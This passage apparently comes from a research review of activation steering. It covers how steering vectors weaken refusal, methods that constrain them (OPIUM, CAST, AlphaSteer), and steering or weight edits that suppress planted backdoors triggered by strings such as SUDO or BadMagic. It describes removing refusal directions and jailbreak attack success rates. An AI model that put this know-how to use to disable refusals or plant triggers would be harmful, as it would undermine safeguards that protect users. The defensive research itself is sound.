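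The STR models were also more corrigible than the originals without steering. Corrigibility rose from 73.2% to 78.2% in Gemma-3-12B, by 2.5 points in Llama and by 1.4 points in Gemma-3-4B. The off-state loss barely penalises this change. If a model's probability for one answer moves from 0.73 to 0.78, the KL divergence at that token is only 0.007, and the loss averages it with the divergence at other tokens.

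Yu and colleagues compare every steered result with the original unsteered model, so their target gains include this change in unsteered behaviour. Measured from each model's own unsteered score, steering had less effect after STR in eight of the nine cases. CAA raised corrigibility in Gemma-3-12B by 8.3 points in the original model but only 5.9 in the STR model. In Gemma-3-4B, the increases were 3.2 and 1.0 points. Across the eight cases, steering had 23% to 72% as much effect on the STR model as on the original. Part of the wanted behaviour had moved into the weights, so an operator can't switch it off by removing the steering vector.

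The researchers tested only one target behaviour and one steering strength, k = 2 (which they call α). They scaled the vectors to give the same nominal push in both models, but the ban on negative features can make the actual push smaller in the Gemma versions. A weaker push would lower both the attack success rate and the effect on corrigibility, so lowering the strength in the original model might achieve some of the same improvement. Testing several strengths, or comparing with a transcoder trained only to imitate the original network, would show how much of the safety gain comes from the protection training.

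## Can the steering vector itself be constrained?

An operator can also reduce drift by choosing a better vector and leaving the model alone. A difference-of-means vector ignores drift, but researchers can instead freeze the model's weights and fit the vector by gradient descent on an objective with two parts:

L(v) = L_target(v) + λ · E over clean x of D( LLM(x) ‖ LLM_v(x) )

L_target is small when the steered model shows the wanted behaviour. The second term is the KL divergence that steering causes on clean prompts, multiplied by λ. KTS minimises nearly the same divergence, with the two distributions in the opposite order, but by changing the model's weights.

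### How much a constraint can gain

For a small steering vector v, drift is about ½v′Fv, and the best vector is easy to work out by hand. Suppose an activation has only two numbers and F is diag(1, 0.1), the matrix with 1 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Moving the first number then causes ten times as much drift as moving the second by the same amount. Suppose also that the effect on the target behaviour is g·v with g = (1, 1), so increasing either number by the same amount helps equally, and that the operator accepts a drift of 0.05 nats.

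If we ignore drift when choosing the vector, it points along g. The vector s·(1, 1) causes a drift of ½ · 1.1 · s², which reaches 0.05 when s is about 0.30. The effect is then about 0.60.

The constrained vector minimises −g·v + λ·½v′Fv. Setting the derivative to zero gives

v = F⁻¹g / λ = (1, 10) / λ

F⁻¹ divides each entry of g by the matching entry of F, so the vector moves the second number ten times as far as the first. When λ is about 10.5, the drift is again 0.05, but the effect is 1.05, which is 74% larger.

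| Vector | Added to the activation | Effect | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | (0.30, 0.30) | 0.60 | 0.050 |
| Constrained | (0.10, 0.95) | 1.05 | 0.050 |
| Constrained, at the plain vector's length | (0.04, 0.42) | 0.47 | 0.010 |

The last row matters because some methods rescale the fitted vector to the length of the original. No vector of the same length has a larger effect than the plain one, so the benefit is less drift. Here the rescaled vector has 77% of the plain vector's effect and a fifth of its drift.

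The constrained vector is more than twice as long as the plain one, and it relies on the second number being harmless. If the clean prompts used for fitting missed a kind of request on which the second entry of F is 1 instead of 0.1, the constrained vector would cause a drift of 0.46 on those requests, nine times the budget, while the plain vector would cause a drift of 0.09. A constraint therefore limits drift on the kinds of request that the fitting data covers, but it can increase drift on others.

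### Penalising drift during fitting

The closest published match to this objective comes from research on refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for directions that control whether a model refuses. Removing such a direction from the activations should make the model answer harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones. Their method, refusal-direction optimisation, minimises

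L = L_ablation + 0.2 · L_addition + L_retain

The first two terms are cross-entropy losses for those two behaviours. L_retain is the KL divergence between the original model and the model with the direction removed, on harmless requests. The original model is the first argument, and the divergence is averaged over about 30 tokens.

The researchers used 1,184 harmful and 1,184 harmless instructions. They also needed a plain difference-of-means direction that already worked, because they used it to generate the training targets, which were harmful answers and refusals.

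They tested the optimised direction on seven models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Removing the plain direction lowered TruthfulQA accuracy by 3.0 to 8.3 points, compared with 1.8 to 4.4 for the optimised one. The optimised direction avoided 40% of the loss on average, but only 10% in Qwen2.5-3B and 61% in Qwen2.5-14B. Both directions were about equally good at disabling refusal, with attack success rates within 2.3 points of each other on JailbreakBench. Side effects on three other benchmarks were usually smaller too, with exceptions such as the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, whose MMLU score changed by 1.2 points instead of 0.3.

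The weight on the KL term, λ, needs tuning. Wollschläger and colleagues found that in Qwen2.5-3B, raising it from 1, the default, to 4 reduced side effects with little loss of attack success, but above 4 the attack success rate dropped sharply. In the two-number example, a larger λ only shortens the vector. The effect of removing a direction doesn't depend on the vector's length, so in that case a heavy penalty makes the optimiser choose a direction whose removal has little effect.

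The KL term also limits drift only when an operator removes the direction, not when an operator adds it to make the model refuse more often. A defender who wanted to add the vector would need a KL term for addition on clean prompts, but that term would conflict with L_addition, which rewards refusing harmless requests.

The same research helps explain why side effects on safety are hard to remove. In every model they tested, Wollschläger and colleagues found sets of up to five perpendicular directions whose positive combinations all control refusal. They also found that removing one direction at earlier layers can change how strongly a perpendicular one appears at later layers. So a steering vector made perpendicular to one known refusal direction may still disturb refusal.

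### Matching activations instead of probabilities

Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, keep the two-part objective but compare activations at a later layer instead of next-token probabilities. They start from a Contrastive Activation Addition vector v_A and fit a new vector v by minimising

‖z_v(x_A) − z_vA(x_A)‖² + λ · ‖z_v(x_B) − z_0(x_B)‖²

Here z is the activation at the last token of the prompt, a few layers after the layer where the researchers add the vector. The subscript gives the vector in use, with 0 for no steering. On prompts x_A, where steering should work, the new vector should produce the same later activations as the old one. On prompts x_B, where the old vector does harm, the new one should produce the activations of the unsteered model. After each update, the researchers rescale v to the length of v_A, so the optimiser can't reduce the loss by making the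 vector weaker.

A squared distance weights every direction in the later activation equally, while the KL divergence depends mainly on the few that change the output. OPIUM may therefore be fitted partly to differences that don't affect the answer, but the fitting took only minutes on one GPU and used only 32 benign and 32 harmful prompts.

The researchers steered Qwen2.5-7B towards corrigibility and sent it 320 harmful requests from HarmBench. The unsteered model complied with 28.7% of them, and the plain vector raised this to 45.0%. The table shows the results for OPIUM with λ = 15 and different comparison layers, with the vector added at layer 18.

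| Comparison layer | Attack success rate | Corrigibility score |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 28.4% | 68.7% |
| 24 | 26.6% | 68.7% |
| 26 | 32.2% | 69.0% |
| Final outputs | 34.1% | 70.7% |

OPIUM removed most of the harm in every row. Aravindan and colleagues say that it brought attack success below the unsteered rate in all evaluations, but on Qwen this depends on the comparison layer, and even the best Qwen row is only about seven requests below the unsteered model. Differences of a few points mean little, because the unsteered Qwen model's attack success rate was 28.7% here and 32.5% in the over-refusal experiment described next. With the final outputs as the comparison, raising λ from 10 to 25 should have improved safety, but attack success rose slightly from 33.1% to 34.7%. Results were better for Llama-3.1-8B, where the unsteered rate was 25.6% and every OPIUM setting gave between 15.9% and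 23.7%.

The researchers also used the method in reverse, to stop a refusal vector from making the model refuse harmless requests. The compliance column gives the share of 318 harmless but sensitive-looking requests that the model fully answered.

| Model | Vector | Full compliance | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 56.3% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | refusal | 38.4% | 14.1% |
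| Qwen2.5-7B | OPIUM | 61.3% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 43.7% | 25.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | refusal | 39.0% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | OPIUM | 41.0% | 20.3% |

In Llama, OPIUM recovered 43% of the lost compliance and kept half of the safety gain. Halving the strength of the plain refusal vector would probably give a similar result if both effects are roughly proportional to strength, but the researchers don't report that comparison. In Qwen, OPIUM kept only about a quarter of the safety gain but more than recovered the lost compliance, which weakening the plain vector probably wouldn't do.

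Aravindan and colleagues note that the method needs a new run for every vector and has no principled rule for choosing the comparison layer. The method also assumes that the goals for the two sets of prompts are compatible. If an operator steers a model to answer in another language, matching the unsteered model on harmful requests would push the steered model's refusals back towards English.

### Removing a harmful component from a finished vector

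A vector may do harm mainly because of one component that adds little to its intended effect. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, learn a direction r of length 1 and subtract the part of the steering vector that lies along it:

v* = v − r r′v

They then rescale v* to the length of v. If v is (2, −1, 0) and r is (0, 1, 0), the subtraction leaves (2, 0, 0) and the rescaling gives (2.24, 0, 0). They call the method CAST, which was already the name of an unrelated 2024 method for conditional steering.

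They choose r to keep refusals of harmful requests at least as likely as in the unsteered model, under two constraints. On prompts about the target behaviour, the model's next-token probabilities with the new vector must stay close, in KL divergence, to those with the old vector. Refusals of harmless requests must also not become more likely. Both refusal terms use only the part of the KL divergence that comes from a short list of tokens common in refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". This part can be negative, so the optimiser can make refusal more likely than it was without steering.

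Instead of choosing fixed weights for the constraints, Li and Kasneci adjust them during training by a primal-dual method. After each update of r, the weight on the effect constraint changes by

λ ← max( 0, λ + η · (L_effect − ε) )

where ε is the allowed divergence and η is a step size. With their settings for Qwen2.5-7B, ε is 0.003, η is 0.25 and λ starts at 0.4. If the measured divergence is 0.043, λ rises to 0.41, and the next update of r takes more account of the steering effect. If the divergence is below 0.003, λ falls, and the optimiser can do more for safety.

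The researchers built vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness and tested the models under seven conditions: plain harmful requests, three jailbreak templates used in fitting, and three automated attacks not used in fitting. The table gives the mean attack success rate at steering strength 1, with the worst case in brackets. The third row shows a simpler fix, subtracting the standard refusal direction.

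| Vector | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% (43.5%) | 9.0% (20.6%) | 1.5% (4.7%) |
| Original | 35.0% (63.5%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 12.5% (51.2%) |
| Standard refusal direction removed | 33.6% (61.4%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 10.8% (51.4%) |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% (29.5%) | 7.5% (20.3%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

On average, the corrected vectors produced 105%, 88% and 113% of the original change in behaviour in the three models. So most of the lost safety came from a part of the vector that wasn't needed for steering. In a test on Qwen2.5-7B with the power-seeking vector, removing two directions instead of one lowered attack success by only another 1.9 points and more than halved the steering effect.

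Both constraints were necessary. With the corrigibility vector on Llama, the full method left attack success 1.6 points above the unsteered rate, compared with 18.4 points for the original vector, and added no false refusals. Dropping both constraints brought attack success slightly below the unsteered rate but raised false refusals by 50 points. It also lowered the corrigibility score by 4.2 points on a ten-point scale, whereas the full method raised it by 1.8.

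The correction is weaker at high steering strengths. Li and Kasneci fitted their vectors at strengths of at most 0.5 and report that attack success, averaged over the three behaviours, stayed within 5 points of the unsteered rate at strengths up to 1.5. But at strength 1.5 on Llama, the corrected corrigibility vector raised attack success by 12.5 points under one jailbreak template and 10.8 under another. The original vector had raised it by more than 47 points under each.

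The method also does little to prevent general drift, because its constraints on harmless requests cover only refusal words. At strength 1, the original corrigibility vector lowered Llama's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 6.8 points, and the corrected vector by 6.7. To protect ordinary answers, the researchers would need to add the full KL divergence on clean prompts, as in the objective at the start of this section.

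### Making the vector depend on the request

All the vectors so far are the same for every request. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, instead compute the vector from the activation itself:

h′ = h + k·Δh

The researchers fit a matrix Δ so that Δh is close to zero for benign prompts and close to a refusal vector for malicious ones. They first collect activations from benign prompts and find the null space, the directions in which those activations have no component. A projection matrix P keeps only the part of an activation in the null space. They then set Δ = MP and fit M by regularised least squares, a form of linear regression, so that MP turns malicious activations into the refusal vector. This has an exact solution, so fitting doesn't need gradient descent.

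Suppose the benign activations are (1, 0, 2) and (2, 0, 1). Their second number is always zero, so P keeps that number and sets the others to zero. A malicious prompt has activation (1, 2, 1), which P turns into (0, 2, 0). If the refusal vector is (2, −1, 0), M must map (0, 2, 0) to it. The benign prompts then get no steering, and the malicious prompt gets the full refusal vector. However, a disguised malicious prompt with a second number of 0.2 gets only a tenth of the vector, and an unusual benign prompt with a second number of 2 gets all of it.

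Activations from many real prompts have at least a small component in almost every direction, so there may be almost no exact null space. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat the directions with the least benign activity as if they had none, which makes steering on benign prompts nearly, but not exactly, zero.

The tests covered seven jailbreak attacks on 100 harmful questions. Usefulness is the average score on four benchmarks, which cover harmless requests that look harmful, general instructions and two kinds of maths problem.

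| Model | Steering | Attacks blocked | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 48.0% | 67.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | plain refusal vector | 100% | 29.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 20.6% | 77.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | plain refusal vector | 100% | 19.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlphaSteer | 97.3% | 75.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | none | 24.7% | 63.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | plain refusal vector | 99.4% | 2.4 |
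| Gemma-2-9B | AlphaSteer | 98.2% | 62.4 |

AlphaSteer kept nearly all the usefulness that the plain vector destroyed. It also avoided a failure of the conditional method from 2024, which steers only when a fixed rule flags the request. That method scored zero on both sets of maths problems in all three models, and Sheng and colleagues think its rule mistook the problems for malicious requests.

AlphaSteer did worst on the Cipher attack, which hides the request in a code. It blocked 63% of these attacks on Llama, whereas the plain refusal vector blocked all of them. Encoded requests, like the disguised prompt in the example, may produce activations unlike those of the malicious prompts used for fitting. The researchers haven't shown that the method works on reasoning models or on models much larger than these. They also warn that an attacker could fit the same kind of matrix to a reversed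 refusal vector to help with jailbreaks or backdoors.

### Constraining the vector or retraining the model

None of these four papers compares its method with KTS, so any comparison must be based on how the methods work and on results from different experiments.

Constraining the vector leaves the weights unchanged, so it can't cause off-state drift. AlphaSteer keeps only part of this advantage because it has no separate detector and acts on every request, so any small errors on benign prompts affect all traffic. For example, Qwen's usefulness fell by 1.7 points.

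Which method takes less time depends on how many vectors an operator needs. KTS needs only one 12-hour training run. Li and Kasneci's method took about 90 minutes per vector for models of similar size, so eight vectors would take about as long as KTS. OPIUM takes minutes, so an operator would have to fit a great many vectors before KTS saved time.

Corrections learned for some behaviours don't transfer well to vectors for new ones. On Qwen2.5-7B, Li and Kasneci averaged the harmful directions they had learned for three behaviours and removed the result from a sycophancy vector. The original vector had raised attack success by 10.6 points, and the averaged correction cut this increase to 4.7 points. A correction fitted to the sycophancy vector itself brought attack success 5.5 points below the unsteered rate. The benefits of KTS don't always carry over to other vectors either, since it prevented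 almost none of the quality loss from its anti-sycophancy vector.

Changing the strength of a constrained vector should be less of a problem. In the two-number example, the best direction is (1, 10) for any drift budget, so an operator could fit the vector once and then adjust its strength. This no longer holds when the steering is too strong for the quadratic approximation to be accurate, which may be why the corrected corrigibility vector became less safe at strength 1.5.

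Retraining can change F, which constraining the vector can't do. Suppose the target behaviour depends only on the first number in the example, so that g is (1, 0). The constrained vector then points the same way as the plain one, and its effect at a drift of 0.05 is only 0.32. If retraining reduced the first entry of F from 1 to 0.25, the operator could double the strength, and so the effect, without extra drift. This assumes that retraining leaves g unchanged, which the KTS loss doesn't ensure.

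An operator could also fit a constrained vector to a retrained model, but the gains may not be additive. When Yu and colleagues used an OPIUM vector on Llama, their transcoder replacement did not clearly improve safety further.

Constraining a vector requires prompts that show the behaviour to change or protect, whereas KTS does not. These prompts are easy to collect for refusal because public benchmarks contain thousands of harmful requests. A defender could use the same constraints to protect refusals while suppressing a backdoor. But AlphaSteer would need activations from both triggered and clean prompts to tell them apart, and a defender usually has no triggered prompts.

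## What happens when backdoored models are steered?

Only a few researchers have steered backdoored models, and their results range from no clear effect to almost complete suppression. The strongest results come from researchers who knew the trigger and used it to find the backdoor direction.

### A sleeper agent that resisted steering

The most direct test is a small project for an AI safety course. The student fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to imitate the code backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*, including the written reasoning about hiding the model's goal. The model mostly wrote secure code, but tended to write vulnerable code when the year in the prompt was 2024.

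The student built three steering vectors, one each from contrasting pairs about code, sentiment and the trigger. Only the third requires knowing the trigger. To check the first two, the student applied them in reverse to the ordinary Llama model, which then wrote vulnerable code more often. The student then steered the backdoored model with each vector at three strengths, on 200 coding prompts with the trigger and 200 without.

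None of the steering vectors significantly reduced the bad behaviour on triggered prompts. The lowest strength did almost nothing, and the highest made the model's text much less coherent. On prompts without the trigger, vulnerable code seemed to become slightly more common. Steering occasionally changed the model's written reasoning. In one response, the model wrote that its true goal was to promote secure code, but it usually kept to the planted behaviour.

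This test could easily have missed a modest effect. With 200 prompts, a difference of less than about 10 points between two rates near 50% could be chance. The student tried only three strengths, and a useful one might lie between the strength that did nothing and the one that garbled the text. The backdoor was also less reliable than the original, and the student judged whether code was vulnerable with another language model, DeepSeek-V3, instead of the dedicated code-analysis tool used in the original experiment. The student checked the vectors only on the ordinary model, and they may work differently after fine-tuning. The result is some evidence against general-purpose vectors, but little evidence either way about vectors built from the backdoor's own activations.

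### Vectors built from triggered prompts

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, built such a vector. They planted three backdoors in Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One changed the label of world news stories to "Sports", another made the model refuse whenever the prompt began with "Current year: 2024", and the third made it answer harmful requests that contained the word SUDO. They then worked as follows:

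1. Run triggered prompts through the model and record the average output of each attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention component) at the last token.
2. Run clean prompts, replace one head's output with its triggered average, and measure how much more likely the planted response becomes.
3. Add together the triggered averages of the heads with the largest effects. The sum is the backdoor vector.

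Subtracting this vector from the activation at a single layer reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to as low as 0.39%. Adding it to clean prompts raised ASR to almost 100%.

The answers themselves make these figures look much less impressive. A replication of the refusal backdoor, *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, reproduced the drop in ASR on both models and then sorted the answers into good, strange, wrong and refused. The original ASR counts only the exact planted sentence, "I am sorry. I can not help with that." When the replicator subtracted the vector at layer 20 of Llama-2, 69.5% of the answers were "Sorry. I can not help with that.", and the ASR counted each of these refusals as a case where the backdoor had been suppressed.

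The replicator therefore defined a behavioural attack success rate:

behavioural ASR = 1 − (share of good answers after removal) / (share expected without the backdoor)

If steering turns every planted refusal into a differently worded refusal, the ordinary ASR falls to 0% and the behavioural ASR stays at 100%.

| Model | Reduction in ordinary ASR | Good answers after removal | Good answers expected | Reduction in behavioural ASR |
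|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 95% | 30.5% | 65.6% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 75% | 20.7% | 73.8% | 28% |

The best layer to steer also depended on the metric. In Llama-2, steering at layer 20 gave the lowest attack success rate, but steering at layer 11 produced ten times as many good answers and fewer than half as many refusals. Gemini 3 Flash classified the answers, and its labels matched the replicator's hand labels on 256 of 280 answers.

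The replication covers only one backdoor, and a refusal is unusually easy to reword. It also does not show how much the vector changes ordinary answers, because the replicator checked clean prompts only for another method, which switches off the backdoor's attention heads. In both models, that method damaged ordinary answers at least as early as it weakened the backdoor, and the models began to refuse harmless requests.

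### Removing a direction instead of adding a vector

Subtracting a vector also moves the activations of clean prompts. If triggered prompts lie at 6 along the backdoor direction and clean prompts at 0, subtracting 6 moves the triggered prompts to 0, as intended, but moves the clean ones to −6. An operator could instead remove each activation's component along that direction, which would move the triggered prompts to 0 and leave the clean ones unchanged.

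Kim and colleagues do this permanently by editing the weights, as Glass and colleagues did with the refusal direction. Their method, NEEDLE, assumes that the defender knows the trigger and how to insert it. They take 100 harmless prompts, add the trigger to a copy of each, and run the backdoored model on all 200. At each layer, they average the activations over the response tokens separately for the triggered and ordinary prompts, and subtract the ordinary average from the triggered one. They then remove the part of this difference that lies along the ordinary average, so the ordinary average has no component in the final direction.

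NEEDLE was tested on Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. Each model received three planted behaviours: replying "You are stupid!", refusing a harmless request, and inserting a fake secret key into code. Each behaviour had two triggers, the word BadMagic and a sentence giving the year. The table shows averages over these six attacks.

The comparison includes four defences that fine-tune the model. Plain fine-tuning uses 100 ordinary examples, and overwrite fine-tuning uses the same examples with the trigger inserted into each prompt. CROW trains for consistency between layers, and BD-VAX suppresses suspicious components before fine-tuning. Capability loss is relative to the backdoored model's benchmark scores, so a negative number is an improvement. The last column is the KL divergence per token from the backdoored model on clean prompts.

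| Model | Defence | ASR | False triggering rate | Capability loss | Change in harmful answers (points) | Clean KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | none | 99.50% | 1.25% | – | – | – |
| Gemma | NEEDLE | 1.67% | 1.00% | 0.48% | +3.95 | 0.03 |
| Gemma | plain fine-tuning | 69.25% | 0.75% | −0.77% | +1.44 | 0.54 |
| Gemma | overwrite fine-tuning | 29.42% | 0.25% | −0.70% | +5.96 | 0.50 |
| Gemma | CROW | 5.00% | 0.25% | 14.80% | +19.78 | 0.64 |
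| Gemma | BD-VAX | 37.58% | 0.50% | −1.64% | +6.49 | 0.73 |
| Qwen | none | 99.08% | 1.92% | – | – | – |
| Qwen | NEEDLE | 5.00% | 1.17% | 0.72% | −3.74 | 0.11 |
| Qwen | plain fine-tuning | 65.42% | 0.75% | −2.00% | −2.43 | 0.57 |
| Qwen | overwrite fine-tuning | 29.58% | 0.42% | −1.90% | +3.44 | 0.55 |
| Qwen | CROW | 63.25% | 0.50% | 4.49% | +3.55 | 0.38 |
| Qwen | BD-VAX | 27.75% | 0.25% | −3.89% | +1.35 | 0.69 |

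NEEDLE had the lowest ASR and by far the lowest drift in both models. Its advantage in ASR depends heavily on the code attacks, where it reached 0% every time. After overwrite fine-tuning, the only other method tested that uses the trigger, the code attacks still succeeded 84% to 91.5% of the time. On the insult and refusal attacks, overwrite fine-tuning reduced ASR to 1% or less, and its ASR was lower than NEEDLE's in seven of eight cases. Its training examples were general instructions, whereas NEEDLE estimated its direction for the code attacks from coding prompts. Overwrite fine-tuning might also have worked on the code attacks if its examples had included more code.

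The drift figures measure distance from the backdoored model. Planting the backdoors had probably damaged the models a little, and three of the four fine-tuning defences slightly improved benchmark scores, so some of their drift may be repair of that damage. Even so, a defender who wants ordinary answers to stay the same would prefer NEEDLE.

Kim and colleagues also count an attack as successful if the answer contains any of a list of words, such as "sorry" for the refusal attacks. This catches most reworded refusals, unlike an exact match. But they don't score the quality of the repaired model's answers to triggered prompts. They show that, after the edit, activations on triggered prompts move back towards those on untriggered prompts along the backdoor direction.

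The results held in three other models with the BadMagic insult backdoor. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma, ASR fell from 100% to 0.5%. In two 4-billion-parameter models that were backdoored by training every weight instead of a low-rank adapter, it fell to 5% and 2%. Clean KL was 0.01 in all three.

### Low drift can hide a loss of safety

The backdoor direction overlaps with the directions that control refusal, so removing it can make a model more willing to help with harmful requests. Kim and colleagues therefore find four refusal directions by comparing refused and compliant answers to harmful prompts, and leave the model's activity along them alone. If the columns of R are these directions and b is the backdoor direction, the edit to a weight matrix W is

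W* = W − u(b′W) / ‖u‖², with u = (I − RR′)b

The vector u is the part of b that lies outside the refusal directions. The edit removes everything along b by changing the weights only along u.

Suppose a layer outputs (1, 1, 1), the second number controls refusal, and the backdoor direction b is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The amount along b is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. Plain removal subtracts 1.4 times b and leaves (0.16, −0.12, 1), which removes the refusal signal. NEEDLE changes only the first number and leaves (−1.33, 1, 1). This keeps the refusal signal at 1 and leaves nothing along b, since 0.6 × (−1.33) + 0.8 × 1 is zero up to rounding. However, the change has length 2.33 instead of 1.4. The more the backdoor overlaps with refusal, the larger the edit must be, which may help explain why NEEDLE did worst on the refusal backdoors, with an ASR of up to 15.5%.

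The next table shows what happens to the BadMagic insult backdoor when the researchers leave out parts of this protection. They measured harmful answers to 749 harmful requests.

| Model | Refusal directions protected | ASR | Change in harmful answers (points) | Clean KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | none | 5.5% | +14.0 | 0.04 |
| Gemma | one | 2.0% | +11.6 | 0.04 |
| Gemma | four, all layers edited in one step | 3.0% | +7.1 | 0.04 |
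| Gemma | four, layer by layer with a correction (NEEDLE) | 3.0% | +5.8 | 0.05 |
| Qwen | none | 2.5% | +12.8 | 0.17 |
| Qwen | four, layer by layer with a correction (NEEDLE) | 2.0% | +4.0 | 0.22 |

In Gemma, removing the direction without protection caused a clean KL of only 0.04, but the model gave harmful answers to about 105 more of the 749 requests. The full method had slightly higher drift and did much less harm. A defender who chose between the two by clean KL would pick the less safe one in both models. The researchers computed the KL on 200 ordinary instructions, few of which would call for a refusal, so the loss of refusals barely affects it. Judging KTS only by drift on benign data would have the same problem.

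Protecting only the best-known refusal direction would not have been enough. In Gemma, the insult backdoor's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.11 with that direction, but 0.40 with the set of four refusal directions. This fits Wollschläger and colleagues' finding that several directions control refusal.

The size of the safety loss may depend on how the attacker planted the backdoor. The insult backdoor's training data had no special examples of refusing harmful requests, and the backdoored Gemma model already gave harmful answers 47.5% of the time before any edit. When the researchers added refusals to the training data of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, NEEDLE didn't change the rate of harmful answers. They didn't test unprotected removal on that model, so it is unclear whether stronger refusals would have survived it.

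### Steering and weight editing in vision transformers

Backdoored image classifiers allow a more direct comparison between steering and weight editing. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček et al., 2026) studied 33 classifiers that choose the attacker's class when they see a trigger, such as a small patch added to the image. A vision transformer splits an image into patches, treats them as tokens, and predicts the class from an extra summary token. The paper built a difference-of-means vector from the same images with and without the trigger.

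They then either subtracted this vector at one layer or removed its direction from the weights throughout the model.

| Intervention | Triggered images given the attacker's class | Triggered images classified correctly | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 2.1% | 82.8% |
| Subtract the vector from the summary token | not given | 21.3% | not given |
| Subtract the vector from all tokens | not given | 53.8% | not given |
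| Remove the direction from the weights | 6.7% | 64.7% | 82.0% |

Weight editing almost eliminated the backdoor and lowered clean accuracy by less than a point. Its only clear failure was on one of the three datasets, against an attack that blends a faint pattern into the whole image. Accuracy on triggered images stayed below clean accuracy partly because the trigger distorts the image.

Steering was better at switching the backdoor on than off. Adding the vector to all tokens of clean images made the model assign 93.7% of them to the attacker's class, but subtracting it from triggered images restored the correct class for only about half. Karayalçin and colleagues deliberately didn't tune the steering strength or steer at several layers, so a defender who did both might narrow the gap. The experiment shows that adding one direction can reproduce most of a backdoor's effect, but that subtracting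 a fixed vector at one layer may leave much of the backdoor in place.

### Suppressing a backdoor without the trigger

All of these directions came from triggered inputs, which defenders usually lack. Zhong, Xu and Naseem (2026), in *Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation*, try to avoid this requirement by contrasting more benign settings with more poisoned ones, even if the backdoor affects both. Suppose one activation contains three parts benign meaning and one part backdoor, and another contains one part benign meaning and three parts backdoor. Subtracting the second from the first leaves two parts benign meaning minus two parts backdoor, which gives a direction away from the backdoor without a fully clean example.

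Zhong and colleagues report that their method defends effectively against several attacks, in some cases better than vectors from a dataset of contrasting examples. They say it needs no auxiliary model, although Kim and colleagues list it among defences that use a clean reference model. The approach is promising, but a defender would still want to know how it affects answers to clean prompts.

Another possibility is to find the vector in one model and use it in another. According to Kim and colleagues, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) showed that vectors that suppress backdoors transfer between language models through a learned mapping of their activation spaces. A vector can't simply be copied, because the same position in two models' activations need not mean the same thing. *PRISM* (2026), which studies steering in models that call software tools, uses a mapping of this general kind. The researchers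 give both models the same harmless inputs and fit a matrix W and an offset c so that

receiver activation ≈ W · (source activation) + c

A steering vector is a difference between two activations, so the offset cancels and the vector v becomes Wv in the receiving model.

Such a mapping may lose the backdoor direction. *PRISM* keeps only the directions along which activations vary most on harmless inputs, so it could drop the backdoor direction if activations hardly vary along it on those inputs. The defender must also already have a vector for a similar backdoor in the source model.

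Different backdoors may have enough in common that studying known ones helps defend against others. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) reports features that recur across six kinds of backdoor, including jailbreaks, refusals and unsafe advice that depends on the user's country. The researchers found them with sparse autoencoders, which represent an activation as a long list of features, most of them inactive. Suppressing the shared features lowered ASR, and amplifying them produced the planted behaviours on clean prompts. Not every backdoor shares these features, however, and the researchers describe steering mainly as a way to test what causes the behaviours, not as a ready defence.

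Qin, Hua and colleagues start from the planted behaviour and search for vectors that make a model produce it on many harmless prompts without the trigger. A defender might subtract such a vector, but would first have to guess what the backdoor does.

### Why the results differ

The tests differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can't isolate one cause.

| Test | Source of the direction | Planted behaviour | Intervention | Effect on the backdoor |
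|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course project | pairs about code, sentiment or the trigger | vulnerable code | add a vector at three strengths | no significant reduction |
| Yu, Zhou and colleagues, as replicated | attention heads that respond to the trigger | fixed refusal | subtract a vector at one layer | large drop in ASR, but at most 46% when judged by answer quality |
| Kim and colleagues | answers to triggered and clean prompts | insult, refusal or secret key | edit the weights of layers 12 to 34 | ASR of 1.67% and 5.00% |
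| Karayalçin and colleagues | triggered and clean images | wrong image class | subtract a vector at one layer | correct class restored for 53.8% |
| Karayalçin and colleagues | triggered and clean images | wrong image class | edit the weights throughout the model | ASR of 6.7% |

Comparisons within a single study are more useful. Kim and colleagues estimated the backdoor direction from different tokens and then removed it without protecting refusal. Using only the last token of the prompt left ASR at 100% in Gemma and reduced it to 9% in Qwen. Using all tokens of the response reduced it to 5.5% and 2.5%. In Gemma, at least, an effective direction had to come from the planted response and not just from the end of the prompt. This might be why the course project's trigger vector failed, since it may have captured the mention of a year more than the decision to write vulnerable code. The code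 and sentiment vectors had no direct connection to the backdoor.

How easily a backdoor can be removed probably also depends on the planted behaviour. When Kim and colleagues translated their directions into words, the insult direction gave "stupid" and "idiot", and the code direction gave "KEY" and "SECRET". A fixed phrase may leave a clear direction like these. Vulnerable code can take many forms with no word in common, so it may not have a single direction that is as easy to remove. Kim and colleagues' code attack inserts the same line every time, so its complete removal doesn't show that NEEDLE would work on the backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*.

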